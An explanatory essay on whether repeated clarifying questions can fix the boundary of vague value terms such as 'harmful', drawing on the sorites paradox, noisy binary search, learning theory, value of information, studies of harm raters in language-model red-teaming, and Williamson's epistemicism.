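# Can Repeated Clarification Settle Vague Value Terms Such as “Harmful”?

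## What makes a word like “harmful” vague, and what would settle it?

A word is *vague* when it has borderline cases and no evident sharp cut-off. A *borderline case* is one in which a competent speaker who knows the relevant facts still cannot say whether the word applies. "Tall", "bald" and "harmful" are vague, but "prime number" is not, because every whole number is either prime or not. Philosophers have argued about vague words since antiquity, and people who write laws or train language models have to use them while the argument continues.

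The natural way to clarify an unclear word is to ask about it. A *learner*, human or machine, asks a *teacher* whether a particular case would be harmful, and the teacher answers or corrects the learner. One such round is a *clarifying exchange*. Whether enough of these exchanges would settle a word like "harmful" depends on what vagueness is and what "settle" means.

### The working week and the sorites paradox

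Suppose we ask competent speakers whether "a working week of n hours harms the worker" is true for each whole number n from 0 to 128. (A 128-hour week leaves under six hours a day for sleep and everything else.) The worker is always the same healthy warehouse clerk, who works these hours for a year, and only the number of hours changes. The speakers answer "no" up to 40 hours, hesitate from 41 to 71, and answer "yes" from 72. These figures are only for illustration.

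These weeks form a *sorites series*, a row of cases in which neighbours hardly differ but the term clearly applies at one end and clearly does not at the other. The name comes from the Greek for "heap", after a puzzle about grains of wheat that historians usually credit to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The puzzle runs as follows with hours instead of grains.

1. A week of 40 hours does not harm the worker.
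2. For every n, if a week of n hours does not harm the worker, neither does a week of n + 1 hours.
3. Therefore a week of 128 hours does not harm the worker.

The second premise is appealing because of what the philosopher Crispin Wright called *tolerance*: a one-hour difference never seems enough to change the verdict. Yet if we start from "does not harm" at 40 hours and apply the premise thirty-two times, we must conclude that 72 hours does not harm either, though everyone says it does. If an hour seems too large a step, the same argument works with 1,920 steps of one minute.

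Rejecting the premise is difficult because it means accepting a sharp boundary. If 40 hours do no harm and 72 do, classical logic implies that for some n from 40 to 71, n hours are harmless and n + 1 are harmful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), competent speakers seem obliged both to draw a line and not to draw one. In an informal version of the paradox, the *forced march*, a questioner leads a speaker along the series and demands a verdict at every step. A learner who asks a teacher about each week in turn does the same thing. The teacher will switch verdicts somewhere or refuse to go on, and it is far from obvious what the learner can infer from where the switch occurs.

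Vagueness should not be defined by the paradox, because most theorists think the argument contains a fallacy, and a word would still be vague after someone identified it. A word can also be vague without a scale. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, considers a person who has some but not all of the capacities that make someone morally responsible, such as rationality and self-governance. "Harmful" has similar cases. A cruel joke that ruins its target's evening and changes nothing else has some features of harm and lacks others, so we can hesitate to call it harmful without comparing it to a series of slightly different jokes.

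Treating the range of hesitation as having sharp edges is itself a simplification. If 40 hours is a clear case and 41 a borderline one, then a single hour separates the clear from the unclear, which is about as hard to believe as a single hour separating the harmless from the harmful. The lack of a clear line between borderline and clear cases is called *higher-order vagueness*. It is a problem for the obvious fix of letting the teacher answer "borderline" as a third option, because the learner can then ask where "no" ends and "borderline" begins. Adding more options only postpones the question.

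Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, they cite as evidence that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, even though it is meaningful. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that the critics confuse higher-order vagueness with a different sort of borderline borderline case. Even if the critics are right, a learner would not find a borderline zone with exact edges. Wright, one of the critics, concludes that no case is definitely borderline, and Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

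### Missing facts, ambiguity, context and disagreement

Many doubtful cases are doubtful only because somebody lacks information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and count him obese if the result exceeds 30. If she is still unsure, she can try a weight-for-height chart, and then ask about the ratio of fat to muscle. The boy is a *relative* borderline case if some further method would decide the matter, and an *absolute* one only if no possible method would.

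We can push the same strategy to its limit with the working week. Suppose we had a complete table giving, for every week of n hours, the added yearly risk r(n) that the clerk falls seriously ill from the hours, and that this risk rose steadily from 1 in 10,000 at 41 hours to 1 in 50 at 72. We would still have to decide how much added risk counts as harm, and "enough risk to count as harm" has borderline cases of its own. Choosing a threshold t gives a cut-off, the smallest n for which r(n) is at least t. But some threshold yields each of the 32 possible cut-offs from 41 to 72, all of them fit every clear verdict, and nothing in the table favours one over the rest. A sudden jump in risk at, say, 55 hours would make one cut-off more attractive, but we would need a further judgment to conclude that harm begins there.

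Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave the first official definition of absolute borderline cases in 1902, attributed the uncertainty to indeterminate habits of language and denied that it came from anyone's ignorance. The definition at the start of this section is neutral, because it leaves open whether a speaker who hesitates is missing a fact or there is no fact to know.

*Ambiguity* is easier to resolve than vagueness. If "harm" can mean physical injury or emotional suffering, the learner can ask which one the teacher means, and one answer settles it. (If the word covers both, as "child" covers boys and girls, it is general rather than ambiguous, but the same question still helps.) A speaker can choose among the senses a word already has, but she can't settle its borderline cases the same way. She can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Even after the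 teacher has said "physical injury", it is as unclear as before whether the clerk's 57-hour week is harmful.

Dependence on *context* is similar. Sixty hours may be harmless for a fisherman in a three-week season and harmful for a nurse on permanent nights, just as a height can be tall for one population and not for another. Specifying the worker, the job and the period removes that variation, but the example specified all three from the beginning and the hesitation remained.

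*Disagreement* is the hardest to distinguish from vagueness because the two often occur together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes borderline cases as producing both competing verdicts and ambivalent judgments. But either can occur without the other. Two people may firmly hold incompatible limits, one of 48 hours and the other of 60, or they may agree that 57 hours is a borderline case. Dougherty illustrates the second possibility with a one-year-old cat. Two people who both find it vague whether he is still a kitten don't agree that he is one, but they aren't disagreeing.

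Counting answers will not show whether people have different sharp limits or no limits at all. Suppose a hundred people each have a private, sharp limit on how long a working week can be before they call it harmful, and these limits are normally distributed around 56 hours with a standard deviation of 5. Then about 16 per cent of them will call a 51-hour week harmful, 50 per cent will call a 56-hour week harmful, and 84 per cent will call a 61-hour week harmful. A hundred people who have no limits, but waver and answer "harmful" with those same probabilities, would on average produce the same curve.

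### Stability, agreement and correctness

To say that a learner's questions *converge* may mean any of three things. Let L be the first week that the learner counts as harmful, T the first that the teacher counts as harmful, and C the first that really is harmful, supposing for the moment that there is such a week. *Stability* means that L has stopped changing. *Agreement* means that L equals T, and *correctness* that L equals C. (A teacher who hesitates has no exact T, and then agreement means matching the teacher's response week by week, hesitation included.)

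A learner can settle on a stable threshold that differs from the teacher's. One who only ever asks about 50 and 62 hours, and hears "no" and "yes" each time, can settle permanently on a threshold of 56. If the teacher would have answered "no" up to 57, they disagree about 56 and 57 hours, and repeating the same two questions will never reveal it. The two can also agree without the threshold being stable. A teacher who reads about burnout may shift her threshold from 58 in January to 54 in June, and a learner who keeps up will agree with her every month.

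Now suppose the teacher and learner both settle on a cutoff of 58 hours while C is 52. They agree on every case, but both are wrong about weeks of 52 to 57 hours. Asking this teacher more questions cannot expose the error, because every answer will match what the learner already thinks. A learner can also be correct while disagreeing with the teacher. If the learner starts at 52 by a lucky guess and the teacher gradually corrects this to 58, the two end up agreeing, but the learner is now wrong.

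All of this assumes that C exists. On some theories, nothing determines the right answer for weeks 41 to 71. Only the clear cases would then have right answers, and any competent learner already got those right before asking any questions.

### External standards and sharp ones

The *extension* of a term is the set of cases to which it applies. An *external standard* is something that fixes the extension and that the parties to an exchange may be unable to find by consulting their own judgments. Whether a term has an external standard and whether its extension has an exact cut-off are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. It is therefore invalid to infer, as people often do, that the use of "harmful" must be up to us because the word has no sharp line, or that harm must begin at an exact point if it is a real feature of the world.

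| | Sharp | Not sharp |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | Epistemicism: one particular week is the first harmful one, and nobody can know which | Vagueness in the moral facts: for some weeks the facts themselves are unsettled |
| **Internal** | A stipulated limit: the parties decide that "harmful" will mean "more than 48 hours" | Close-enough agreement: the parties differ over a few weeks, and no decision hangs on those |

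Epistemicists accept the hidden cut-off implied by classical logic and explain hesitation as ignorance of where it lies. On Timothy Williamson's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the cut-off depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word. It is external to a learner and a teacher only in the sense that they cannot survey all those dispositions and do not know how the cut-off depends on them.

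An external standard may itself be vague, however. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) argues that if moral properties are part of the deep structure of the world, independently of how anyone thinks of it, then moral vagueness would remain even for omniscient speakers of a perfect language. Her example is a series of cases in which a father in a park takes his eyes off his two-year-old for longer and longer, from one second, which is permissible, to five minutes, which is not.

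The 48-hour rule shows that a sharp line need not be external. It has an exact cut-off because somebody wrote one down, and the parties can find it by reading what they wrote. But adopting the rule changes the subject, because a manager gains a useful tool for drawing up rosters without discovering anything about harm. People can still criticise such a rule, for instance because a limit of 20 hours would overturn verdicts that everyone gives without hesitation, but they would be saying that the rule is a bad choice, not that it is false.

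Close-enough agreement requires less than exact agreement. If the learner counts a work week as harmful from 57 hours and the teacher from 58, they disagree only about a 57-hour week, which an employer who schedules only in blocks of ten hours will never assign.

### Raters without a definition

Anyone who collects many judgments about what is "harmful" must take a position, if only by default, on what settles the word's meaning. An early example comes from *red teaming*, the practice of probing a language model for harmful output so that its developers can reduce it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers wrote, "We do not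 define what 'harmful' means", because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and they left the workers to decide what counted as harmful.

Those choices then trained a second model to score new replies for harmlessness, so the workers' judgments became the standard. Comparisons can also be vague. Dougherty points out that it can be vague which of two men is balder if one has 1,000 hairs spread over his head and the other has 1,500 clustered above his ears, and "more harmful" seems vague in the same way. A worker who had to pick one of two replies could not record that the comparison was vague.

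In a follow-up, Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on a related question, how successful an attack had been at getting the assistant to say something bad. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts on a five-point scale. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 when the ratings included those of the person who wrote the attack. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. Vagueness may account for some of the disagreement, but we can't tell from the figures how much. The researchers also doubted whether the reviewers knew enough chemistry to judge a recipe for methamphetamine, and disagreement over that would come from missing facts rather than vagueness.

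Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, quote the sentence about not defining "harmful" as an example of a *descriptive* approach, which lets raters use their own meanings. They contrast it with a *prescriptive* approach, in which detailed guidelines impose a single reading. They expect less dispute at the extremes than at the margins, much as with the working week, and note that even detailed guidelines do not remove all disagreement.

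Papers still often leave the word undefined. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from a search in June 2025. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 borrowed one from earlier work, 18 left it to the evaluating model, and 23 gave none. Automated evaluators also draw the boundary in different places. Some count any reply that does not refuse, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. This difference looks more like ambiguity than vagueness, and a stated definition would remove it, but what counts as "plausibly" would remain unsettled. Wan and colleagues also had one annotator label replies by hand using a written guideline, and they treat these labels as a reference point, not as the truth. An evaluator that matched every label would agree with that annotator, but whether it was also correct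 would depend on whether there is a C.

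## How far can repeated questions narrow the boundary?

The learner can first try to find the teacher's own cut-off, which is easier than establishing whether any week really is the first harmful one. Suppose the teacher has exactly one cut-off and always answers in line with it. She calls a week of 0 hours harmless and a week of 128 hours harmful, so her cut-off lies in one of the 128 one-hour gaps between them.

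### Halving the interval

A learner who starts at one hour and works upwards, as in the forced march, may need 127 questions. It is much quicker to ask about the week in the middle, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. If the first week that the teacher counts as harmful is 58 hours, the search runs like this:

| Week asked about | Answer | Possible first harmful weeks | How many |
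|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | harmful | 1 to 64 | 64 |
| 32 | not harmful | 33 to 64 | 32 |
| 48 | not harmful | 49 to 64 | 16 |
| 56 | not harmful | 57 to 64 | 8 |
| 60 | harmful | 57 to 60 | 4 |
| 58 | harmful | 57 to 58 | 2 |
| 57 | not harmful | 58 | 1 |

Seven questions are enough because each answer halves the number of possible cut-offs, and log₂ 128 = 7. No scheme of yes-or-no questions can guarantee success in six, since six answers form only 64 patterns and there are 128 cut-offs to tell apart. Finer steps require few extra questions. With one-minute steps, there are 7,680 possible cut-offs, and 13 questions are enough to find the right one.

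Learning theorists call the set of hypotheses that fit every answer so far the *version space*, which here is the third column of the table. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of learning on the same kind of problem. To locate a threshold to within a thousandth of the scale, a learner that receives random labelled examples needs about 1,000 of them, while one that chooses its questions by halving the remaining range needs about ten. For an error of ε, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives these numbers as of order 1/ε and log(1/ε). A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. Our teacher could say that 57 hours is harmless and 58 harmful, but only if they did not find "harmful" vague.

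Halving works this fast only under strict conditions. There must be a single cut-off. If a ten-hour week also harmed the clerk, because he could not live on the pay, the learner in the search above would never find out, since it asks about nothing below 32 hours. The cases must also differ in only one respect, or there is no "middle" to ask about. And the answers must never change, because the learner never checks them. Suppose the teacher misspeaks once and calls 48 hours harmful. The learner then asks about 40, 44, 46 and 47 hours and hears a sincere "not harmful" each time. None of these answers reveals the mistake, so the learner settles on 48, which is ten hours too low.

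### A teacher who wavers

Now replace her with a teacher who has no fixed cut-off. Her chance of answering "harmful" is 0 up to 40 hours and 1 from 72 hours, and in between it rises in a straight line:

p(n) = (n − 40) / 32

The teacher answers "harmful" a quarter of the time at 48 hours, half the time at 56 and three-quarters of the time at 64. The *response curve* of a teacher or a group is the share of "harmful" answers at each point of the series. We assume for now that each answer is independent of earlier ones.

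Halving still ends after seven questions, because the learner discards half of the interval whatever the answer is. It also always ends between 40 and 72 hours, since the teacher never wavers outside that range. But the endpoint varies between runs. If we work through every branch of the search, about 19 per cent of runs end with a first harmful week of 41 to 48 hours, 28 per cent with 49 to 56, 28 per cent with 57 to 64, and 25 per cent with 65 to 72. Two runs with the same teacher end at the same week only about 6 per cent of the time.

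The most common result is 65 hours, which occurs in 14 per cent of runs. Results of 56 and 57 hours, where the teacher is most evenly divided, occur in about 5 per cent each. This difference is due to the learner's first question, not to harm. That question is about 64 hours, and one time in four the teacher answers "not harmful". The learner then never asks about 64 hours or less again, and because the teacher calls most longer weeks harmful, the learner tends to end up just above 64. A different first question would lead to a different most common result.

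Every run produces stability. Seven answers to a halving search always fit exactly one cut-off, so the learner ends with a definite threshold and no reason to change it. The learner never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so it cannot tell this teacher from the consistent one after a single run. The run does not produce agreement, because the teacher has no cut-off for the learner to match. If the learner settles on 65 hours and asks about a 65-hour week again, she will answer "not harmful" 22 per cent of the time. The run also does not show that 65 is correct.

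Real people waver like this. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1978 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to categories such as fruit, and asked again some weeks later. Participants disagreed with one another about some items, such as olives, and were also more likely to change their own answers about those items.

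### Asking the same question again

A learner can deal with unreliable answers by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. This works well when the error rate is fixed. Suppose the consistent teacher, with her cut-off at 58 hours, gives the wrong answer one time in five, whichever week she is asked about. If the learner asks each question 15 times, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.4 per cent. All seven majorities are right at least 97 per cent of the time, and the learner needs 105 answers in total. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a bound on the number of answers this strategy needs at any error rate α below one half. The bound grows with 1/(½ − α)², so under this bound an error rate of 49 per cent requires 900 times as many answers as one of 20 per cent.

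The wavering teacher's error rate depends on the question. Her answers are reliable at 30 or 90 hours, where the learner doesn't need them, and approach a coin flip near the boundary it is looking for. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study this situation using a model that Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg introduced in 2007. The model has a row of n coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before it. The learner may flip any coin as often as it likes and must find where the chance of heads crosses a target τ. Because neighbouring coins may be almost identical, the learner only has to find a place where the chance is within ε of τ. This takes on the order of (1/ε²) log n flips. One of their examples is the LD50 of a poison, the dose that kills half of a population. Doses close to the LD50 also kill about half, so each test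 there gives little information.

The cost is easy to work out for the clerk. The teacher calls 56 hours harmful 50 per cent of the time and 57 hours harmful 53.1 per cent of the time. With N independent answers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share near one half is ±0.98/√N. To bring it down to the difference of 1/32, the learner needs

N = (0.98 × 32)² ≈ 983,

or about 1,000 answers about a single week. Even then it would detect the difference only about half the time, and to detect it four times in five would take about 2,000. At four hours from the midpoint, about 60 answers are enough for the same margin. At one minute from it, the learner needs three and a half million.

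The leading term in Gretta and Price's bound for the whole search is 2τ(1 − τ)/ε² times the natural logarithm of n. With τ at one half and 128 gaps, that comes to about 155 answers if the learner can be off by four hours, and about 2,500 if it can be off by one. These are worst-case figures and leave out smaller terms. A search that took seven questions can now take thousands, and each halving of the tolerance multiplies the number of questions by four instead of adding one.

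A thousand independent answers about one week would also be hard to get. A teacher who has just said that 57 hours is harmful will remember that answer and probably repeat it. If the learner asks a thousand different people instead, it gets the response curve of a group, which may look the same whether each member has a sharp personal limit or none.

Suppose the learner estimates the midpoint at 56 hours, to within a few minutes. A 56-hour week is then equally likely to be called "harmful" or "not harmful". Treating that midpoint as the boundary of "harmful" is a further step, which the learner took when it set the target τ to one half. A target of 90 per cent would have given 68.8 hours. A regulator who worries more about missing a harm than about a false alarm might choose 10 per cent, which gives 43.2 hours. All three points are equally real, and the learner can estimate each as precisely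 as its number of questions allows, but the answers give no reason to prefer one target. Similarly, no one supposes that a poison becomes deadly at its LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals. The response curve is compatible with a hidden cut-off at 52 hours or with no cut-off at all.

### Letting the teacher answer "borderline"

The teacher's answers about 57 hours may be random because she has to choose between two options. If she could say "borderline", she might say it every time. But the learner would then have to find two boundaries instead of one, and it would gain nothing if higher-order vagueness made them as blurred as the original.

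Hampton and colleagues gave 32 students 150 statements to judge, and the same statements again a week later. Half of the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others could also say that they were not 100 per cent sure, and were told to use "true" and "false" only when completely certain. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers merged the "unsure" answers with "true" and "false" in turn. The extra option helped on statements of general knowledge, where the share of consistent answers was 82 per cent without it and 90 per cent with it. On statements about what belongs to a category such as fruit, sport or tool, the corresponding shares were 82 and 81 per cent.

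The researchers had predicted that an "unsure" option would not make people more consistent about categories. They argued that people judge how similar a thing is to their idea of the category and compare the result with a threshold, and that both the judgment and the threshold vary from one occasion to the next. An "unsure" option adds a second threshold without reducing this variation, so it is as hard to be consistent about what is certainly a fruit as about what is a fruit. By contrast, someone who does not know a fact can often tell that she doesn't know it, and will say so again next week. Participants were not asked what is harmful. Still, across the whole series of experiments, the option improved consistency for factual knowledge but not for conceptual knowledge or matters of personal identity, and a judgment about harm seems closer to the conceptual kind.

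If the same holds for the clerk, the curves for "clearly harmful" and "clearly harmless" will both be about as gradual as the old one, with the first shifted towards longer weeks and the second towards shorter ones. At the earlier rate of about 2,500 answers per midpoint, finding both midpoints to within an hour would take about 5,000 answers.

Hesitation can still be useful evidence. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) consider a teacher who may answer wrongly or decline to answer, and who declines more often the closer a case is to the boundary. Their learner repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the remaining interval. If the teacher declines clearly more often at the middle point than at the lower one, the boundary must be nearer to the middle point than to the lower one, and the learner discards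 the lowest quarter. It does the same at the upper end, and it also compares the ordinary answers in case the refusals are uninformative.

The learner can find the boundary from refusals alone if their rate rises steeply enough towards it. Suppose that very close to the boundary the teacher almost never answers and is almost guessing when she does, and that both her willingness to answer and her advantage over guessing grow in proportion to the distance from it. Halving the tolerance then roughly doubles the number of questions, whereas the bound for an earlier method implies an eightfold increase. But if she declines equally often throughout a zone, as in Yan and colleagues' example of a teacher who declines 68 per cent of the time across a fifth of the scale, her refusals do not show where in the zone the boundary lies. A teacher who said "borderline" to every week from 41 to 71 hours would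 be just as unhelpful. Yan and colleagues' proofs also assume that every case has a correct label and that hesitation peaks where the labels change; without that assumption, the learner has found only the week about which the teacher hesitates most.

### When harm depends on more than hours

So far we have varied only the clerk's hours. Whether we call a week of work harmful also depends on whether he agreed to it, what he earns and how old he is, and each such factor increases the number of questions needed to find the boundary.

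A standard bound from learning theory gives an idea of how much. Suppose a learner receives m random cases with correct labels and keeps any rule that fits them all. A bad rule, one that is wrong about more than a share ε of cases, fits a random case with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there were H rules to begin with, the chance that any bad one survives is therefore below H × e^(−εm). To keep this chance under δ, it is enough to have

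m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 128 possible cut-offs, and with ε and δ both at 5 per cent, the bound is 157 cases. If three yes-or-no factors also matter (he consented, he is well paid, he is an adult) and each of the eight combinations can have its own cut-off, there are 128⁸ possible rules and the bound rises to about 840 cases. Ten such factors produce 1,024 combinations and a bound of about 99,000. A learner that can choose its questions and has a perfectly consistent teacher needs only seven per combination, but that is still 7,168 questions, and the number doubles with each further factor.

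The learner can avoid the explosion by assuming that the factors combine in a simple way. If each factor has a fixed weight and a week is harmful when the weighted total passes some threshold, each rule is a flat boundary in a space with one dimension per factor. There are infinitely many such rules, so the bound replaces ln H with the *VC dimension*, multiplied by a factor that depends on ε. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Zhu and colleagues note that it is d + 1 for flat boundaries in d dimensions, so each new factor adds only one.

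However, the assumption that weights are fixed is a substantive claim about harm, and it may be false. We might think that the clerk's consent makes ten extra hours acceptable if he is forty, but makes no extra hours acceptable if he is fourteen. No single weight for consent can represent that, so a learner restricted to fixed weights can't learn it, however many cases it sees. Consent and good pay also have borderline cases, which we left out by treating them as yes-or-no factors.

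The bound's ε is also easy to misread because it measures error as a share of the cases the learner is likely to meet. If only one clerk in thirty works between 41 and 71 hours, a learner can satisfy a 5 per cent target while disagreeing with the teacher about every doubtful week.

### When a question is worth asking

Nobody would collect a thousand answers about a 57-hour week without a reason. Decision theorists measure what a question is worth by its *value of information*: the expected result of acting on the answer, minus the expected result of acting without it. In symbols, if U(a) is the value of taking action a, it is

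E[ max over a of E(U(a) | answer) ] − max over a of E(U(a)).

Suppose a manager can give the clerk 60 hours or 40, and the company doctor must approve the roster. The long roster earns an extra £1,000 if the doctor accepts it and loses £2,000 if she later rejects it. The short one neither gains nor loses. The manager thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the doctor will accept 60 hours. Without asking, the long roster is worth 0.4 × £1,000 − 0.6 × £2,000 = −£800 on average, so he should choose the short one. If he asks first, he can use the long roster only when she accepts it, which is worth 0.4 × £1,000 = £400 on average, so he should ask if asking costs less than that. If he were already 99 per cent sure of her approval, the same question would be worth only £20. If he were choosing between 35 and 75 hours, and everyone already knew the verdict on each, asking about the hours in between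 would be worth nothing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into an AI assistant called REVOIR. When a request is unclear, a language model proposes several readings of it and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under every reading, revises the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for asking and answering, is higher than the estimate for responding at once. If the user can correct a bad response, REVOIR also counts the value of the correction, and sometimes it does better to act first.

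One test used ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

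The other test used questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. In one comparison, with a small language model and users who could correct the answer, REVOIR scored 0.57 out of 1 for correctness with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. Another method, which kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level, scored 0.54 with 11.9. The differences in correctness are small, but there was little room for improvement because the same model scored 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.62 when it was given the right answer.

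Language models played the users in both tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people review 89 of the question-answering conversations. The reviewers agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of them, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, which its designers acknowledge is short-sighted. In a halving search, the first answer often changes no decision by itself and is useful only because it improves the next question. An assistant that assesses the value of each question separately may never start such a search.

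*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on simulated users before running a test with real people. The training removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them through questions. With a patient simulated user and one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent of what was missing, against 27.7 per cent for the untrained one. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 13.6 and 14.8 per cent, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the trained models decided for themselves when to stop asking, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with one question per missing detail.

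In the human study, 76 participants each tried to get an image generator to reproduce six pictures, for 456 sessions in total. They could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the results were closer to the target with the trained model. Its questions and the participants' answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more in total (267 words against 195), but they finished sooner.

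Participants in this study could look at the target picture throughout, but Pranav M R and colleagues note that in ordinary use people's preferences may be uncertain or still changing. The simulated users in both studies also had fixed preferences or meanings. The questions therefore recovered something definite that the user had not yet said, which is closer to resolving an ambiguity than to settling a borderline case.

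When we ask the wavering teacher about a 57-hour week, she has no picture to check. If the learner wants to predict her next verdict on that week, it will be right half the time by guessing. The thousand answers raise that to 53.1 per cent, and a million would raise it no further. If it wants to be correct about harm, it cannot tell how much evidence her answers provide without knowing how they relate to the truth.

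## If there is a sharp boundary, can a learner come to know it?

Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot know. If he is right, the learner's question about a 57-hour week has a correct answer that the learner cannot discover through any number of clarifying exchanges.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, holds that an epistemicist must give us a reason to believe in the hidden cut-offs and explain why we cannot locate them. The explanation matters more to a learner, because better data might remove some obstacles to knowledge.

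### From classical logic to a cut-off

Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, sets out an argument for cut-offs that adds only two assumptions about truth to classical logic. The assumptions are that someone who says that something is so speaks truly if and only if it is so, and falsely if and only if it is not. By the law of excluded middle, a 57-hour week either harms the clerk or does not, so anyone who says that it does speaks either truly or falsely. The same goes for every other week, so there is a first week of which "harmful" is true.

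Mathematicians rely on classical logic with great success, and epistemicists see no reason to give up any of it if they can explain our hesitation another way. Their main rivals, the supervaluationists, count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Supervaluationists keep excluded middle, but as Domosławski explains, they lose proof by cases, the rule that if something follows from each of two alternatives, it follows from "one or the other". They reply that mathematical terms are precise, so the rule still works in mathematics. Epistemicists answer that we also apply mathematics to imprecise things, as we have been doing with harm.

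The argument does not show where the cut-off is, and it would work just as well for a word that everyone used carelessly. Critics therefore ask how millions of inconsistent uses of "harmful" could put the cut-off at 56 hours rather than 57. Williamson answers that meaning *supervenes* on use, so two communities could not mean different things by "harmful" unless they also used it differently. However, he denies that meaning can be calculated from use by a formula. Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, quote a passage in which he rejects two obvious candidates for the cut-off, the point where a majority assents and the point where everyone does. If half of all speakers call a 56-hour week harmful and all of them call a 72-hour week harmful, the shortest harmful week need not be either.

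Speakers' use of "harmful" might also be perfectly balanced, with as much in favour of calling a week harmful as against it. For Williamson, "the week is harmful" then counts as false by default, because a statement is false unless use makes it true. This breaks the tie, but the result seems to depend on which word we start with. If the use of "harmless" is balanced too, it is also false that the week is harmless. We could avoid this by defining "harmless" as "not harmful", but we could equally define "harmful" as "not harmless", and then the same week would count as harmful.

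Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin raise a more general objection, which Domosławski discusses. Epistemicists must hold that, for every vague word, the way people use it singles out exactly one cut-off. Williamson doubts that we will ever learn enough about how use determines meaning to find these cut-offs, so it is unclear what entitles him to claim that use always singles one out. He can fall back on the logical argument, which is meant to show that a cut-off exists without explaining what determines it. Supervaluationists have a similar problem, because their theory requires use to separate the acceptable ways of making "harmful" precise from the unacceptable ones.

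Epistemicists can say that ordinary speakers understand "harmful". Williamson takes full understanding to be "complete induction into a practice" that determines a meaning, and people can take part in the practice without being able to work out everything it determines.

### Margins for error

Suppose the shortest harmful week is in fact 56 hours, and that differences in how people speak, too small for anyone to notice, would have moved this boundary by up to five hours in either direction. The boundary could then easily have been anywhere from 51 to 61 hours.

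Williamson combines this with a principle called *safety*, that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who correctly guesses that a jar holds 1,342 sweets does not know it, because she could easily have guessed wrong. The table applies the principle to the clerk.

| Week | If harm begins at 51 | If it begins at 56 (as it does) | If it begins at 61 | Can anyone know the verdict? |
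|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful | yes |
| 51 | harmful | not harmful | not harmful | no |
| 55 | harmful | not harmful | not harmful | no |
| 56 | harmful | harmful | not harmful | no |
| 60 | harmful | harmful | not harmful | no |
| 61 | harmful | harmful | harmful | yes |

If the teacher says that a 58-hour week is harmful, she is right. But if usage had been slightly different and harm had begun at 60 hours, she would have said the same thing and been wrong. She is right only by luck, so she does not know that the week is harmful. No verdict on a week of 51 to 60 hours counts as knowledge, even if it is correct. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* explains that, on this view, our use of the language fixes one correct sharp interpretation, but others could easily have been correct, and a sentence is knowable only if it is true on all of them.

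One might object that if usage had been different, the teacher's sentence would have meant something else, so she would not have been wrong about harm. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson distinguishes two ways "Jack is bald" could have been false instead of true. Jack might have had more hair, or his scalp might have been exactly the same while people used "bald" for a slightly more demanding property. Most discussions of safety consider only the first, but Williamson attributes our ignorance in borderline cases to the second.

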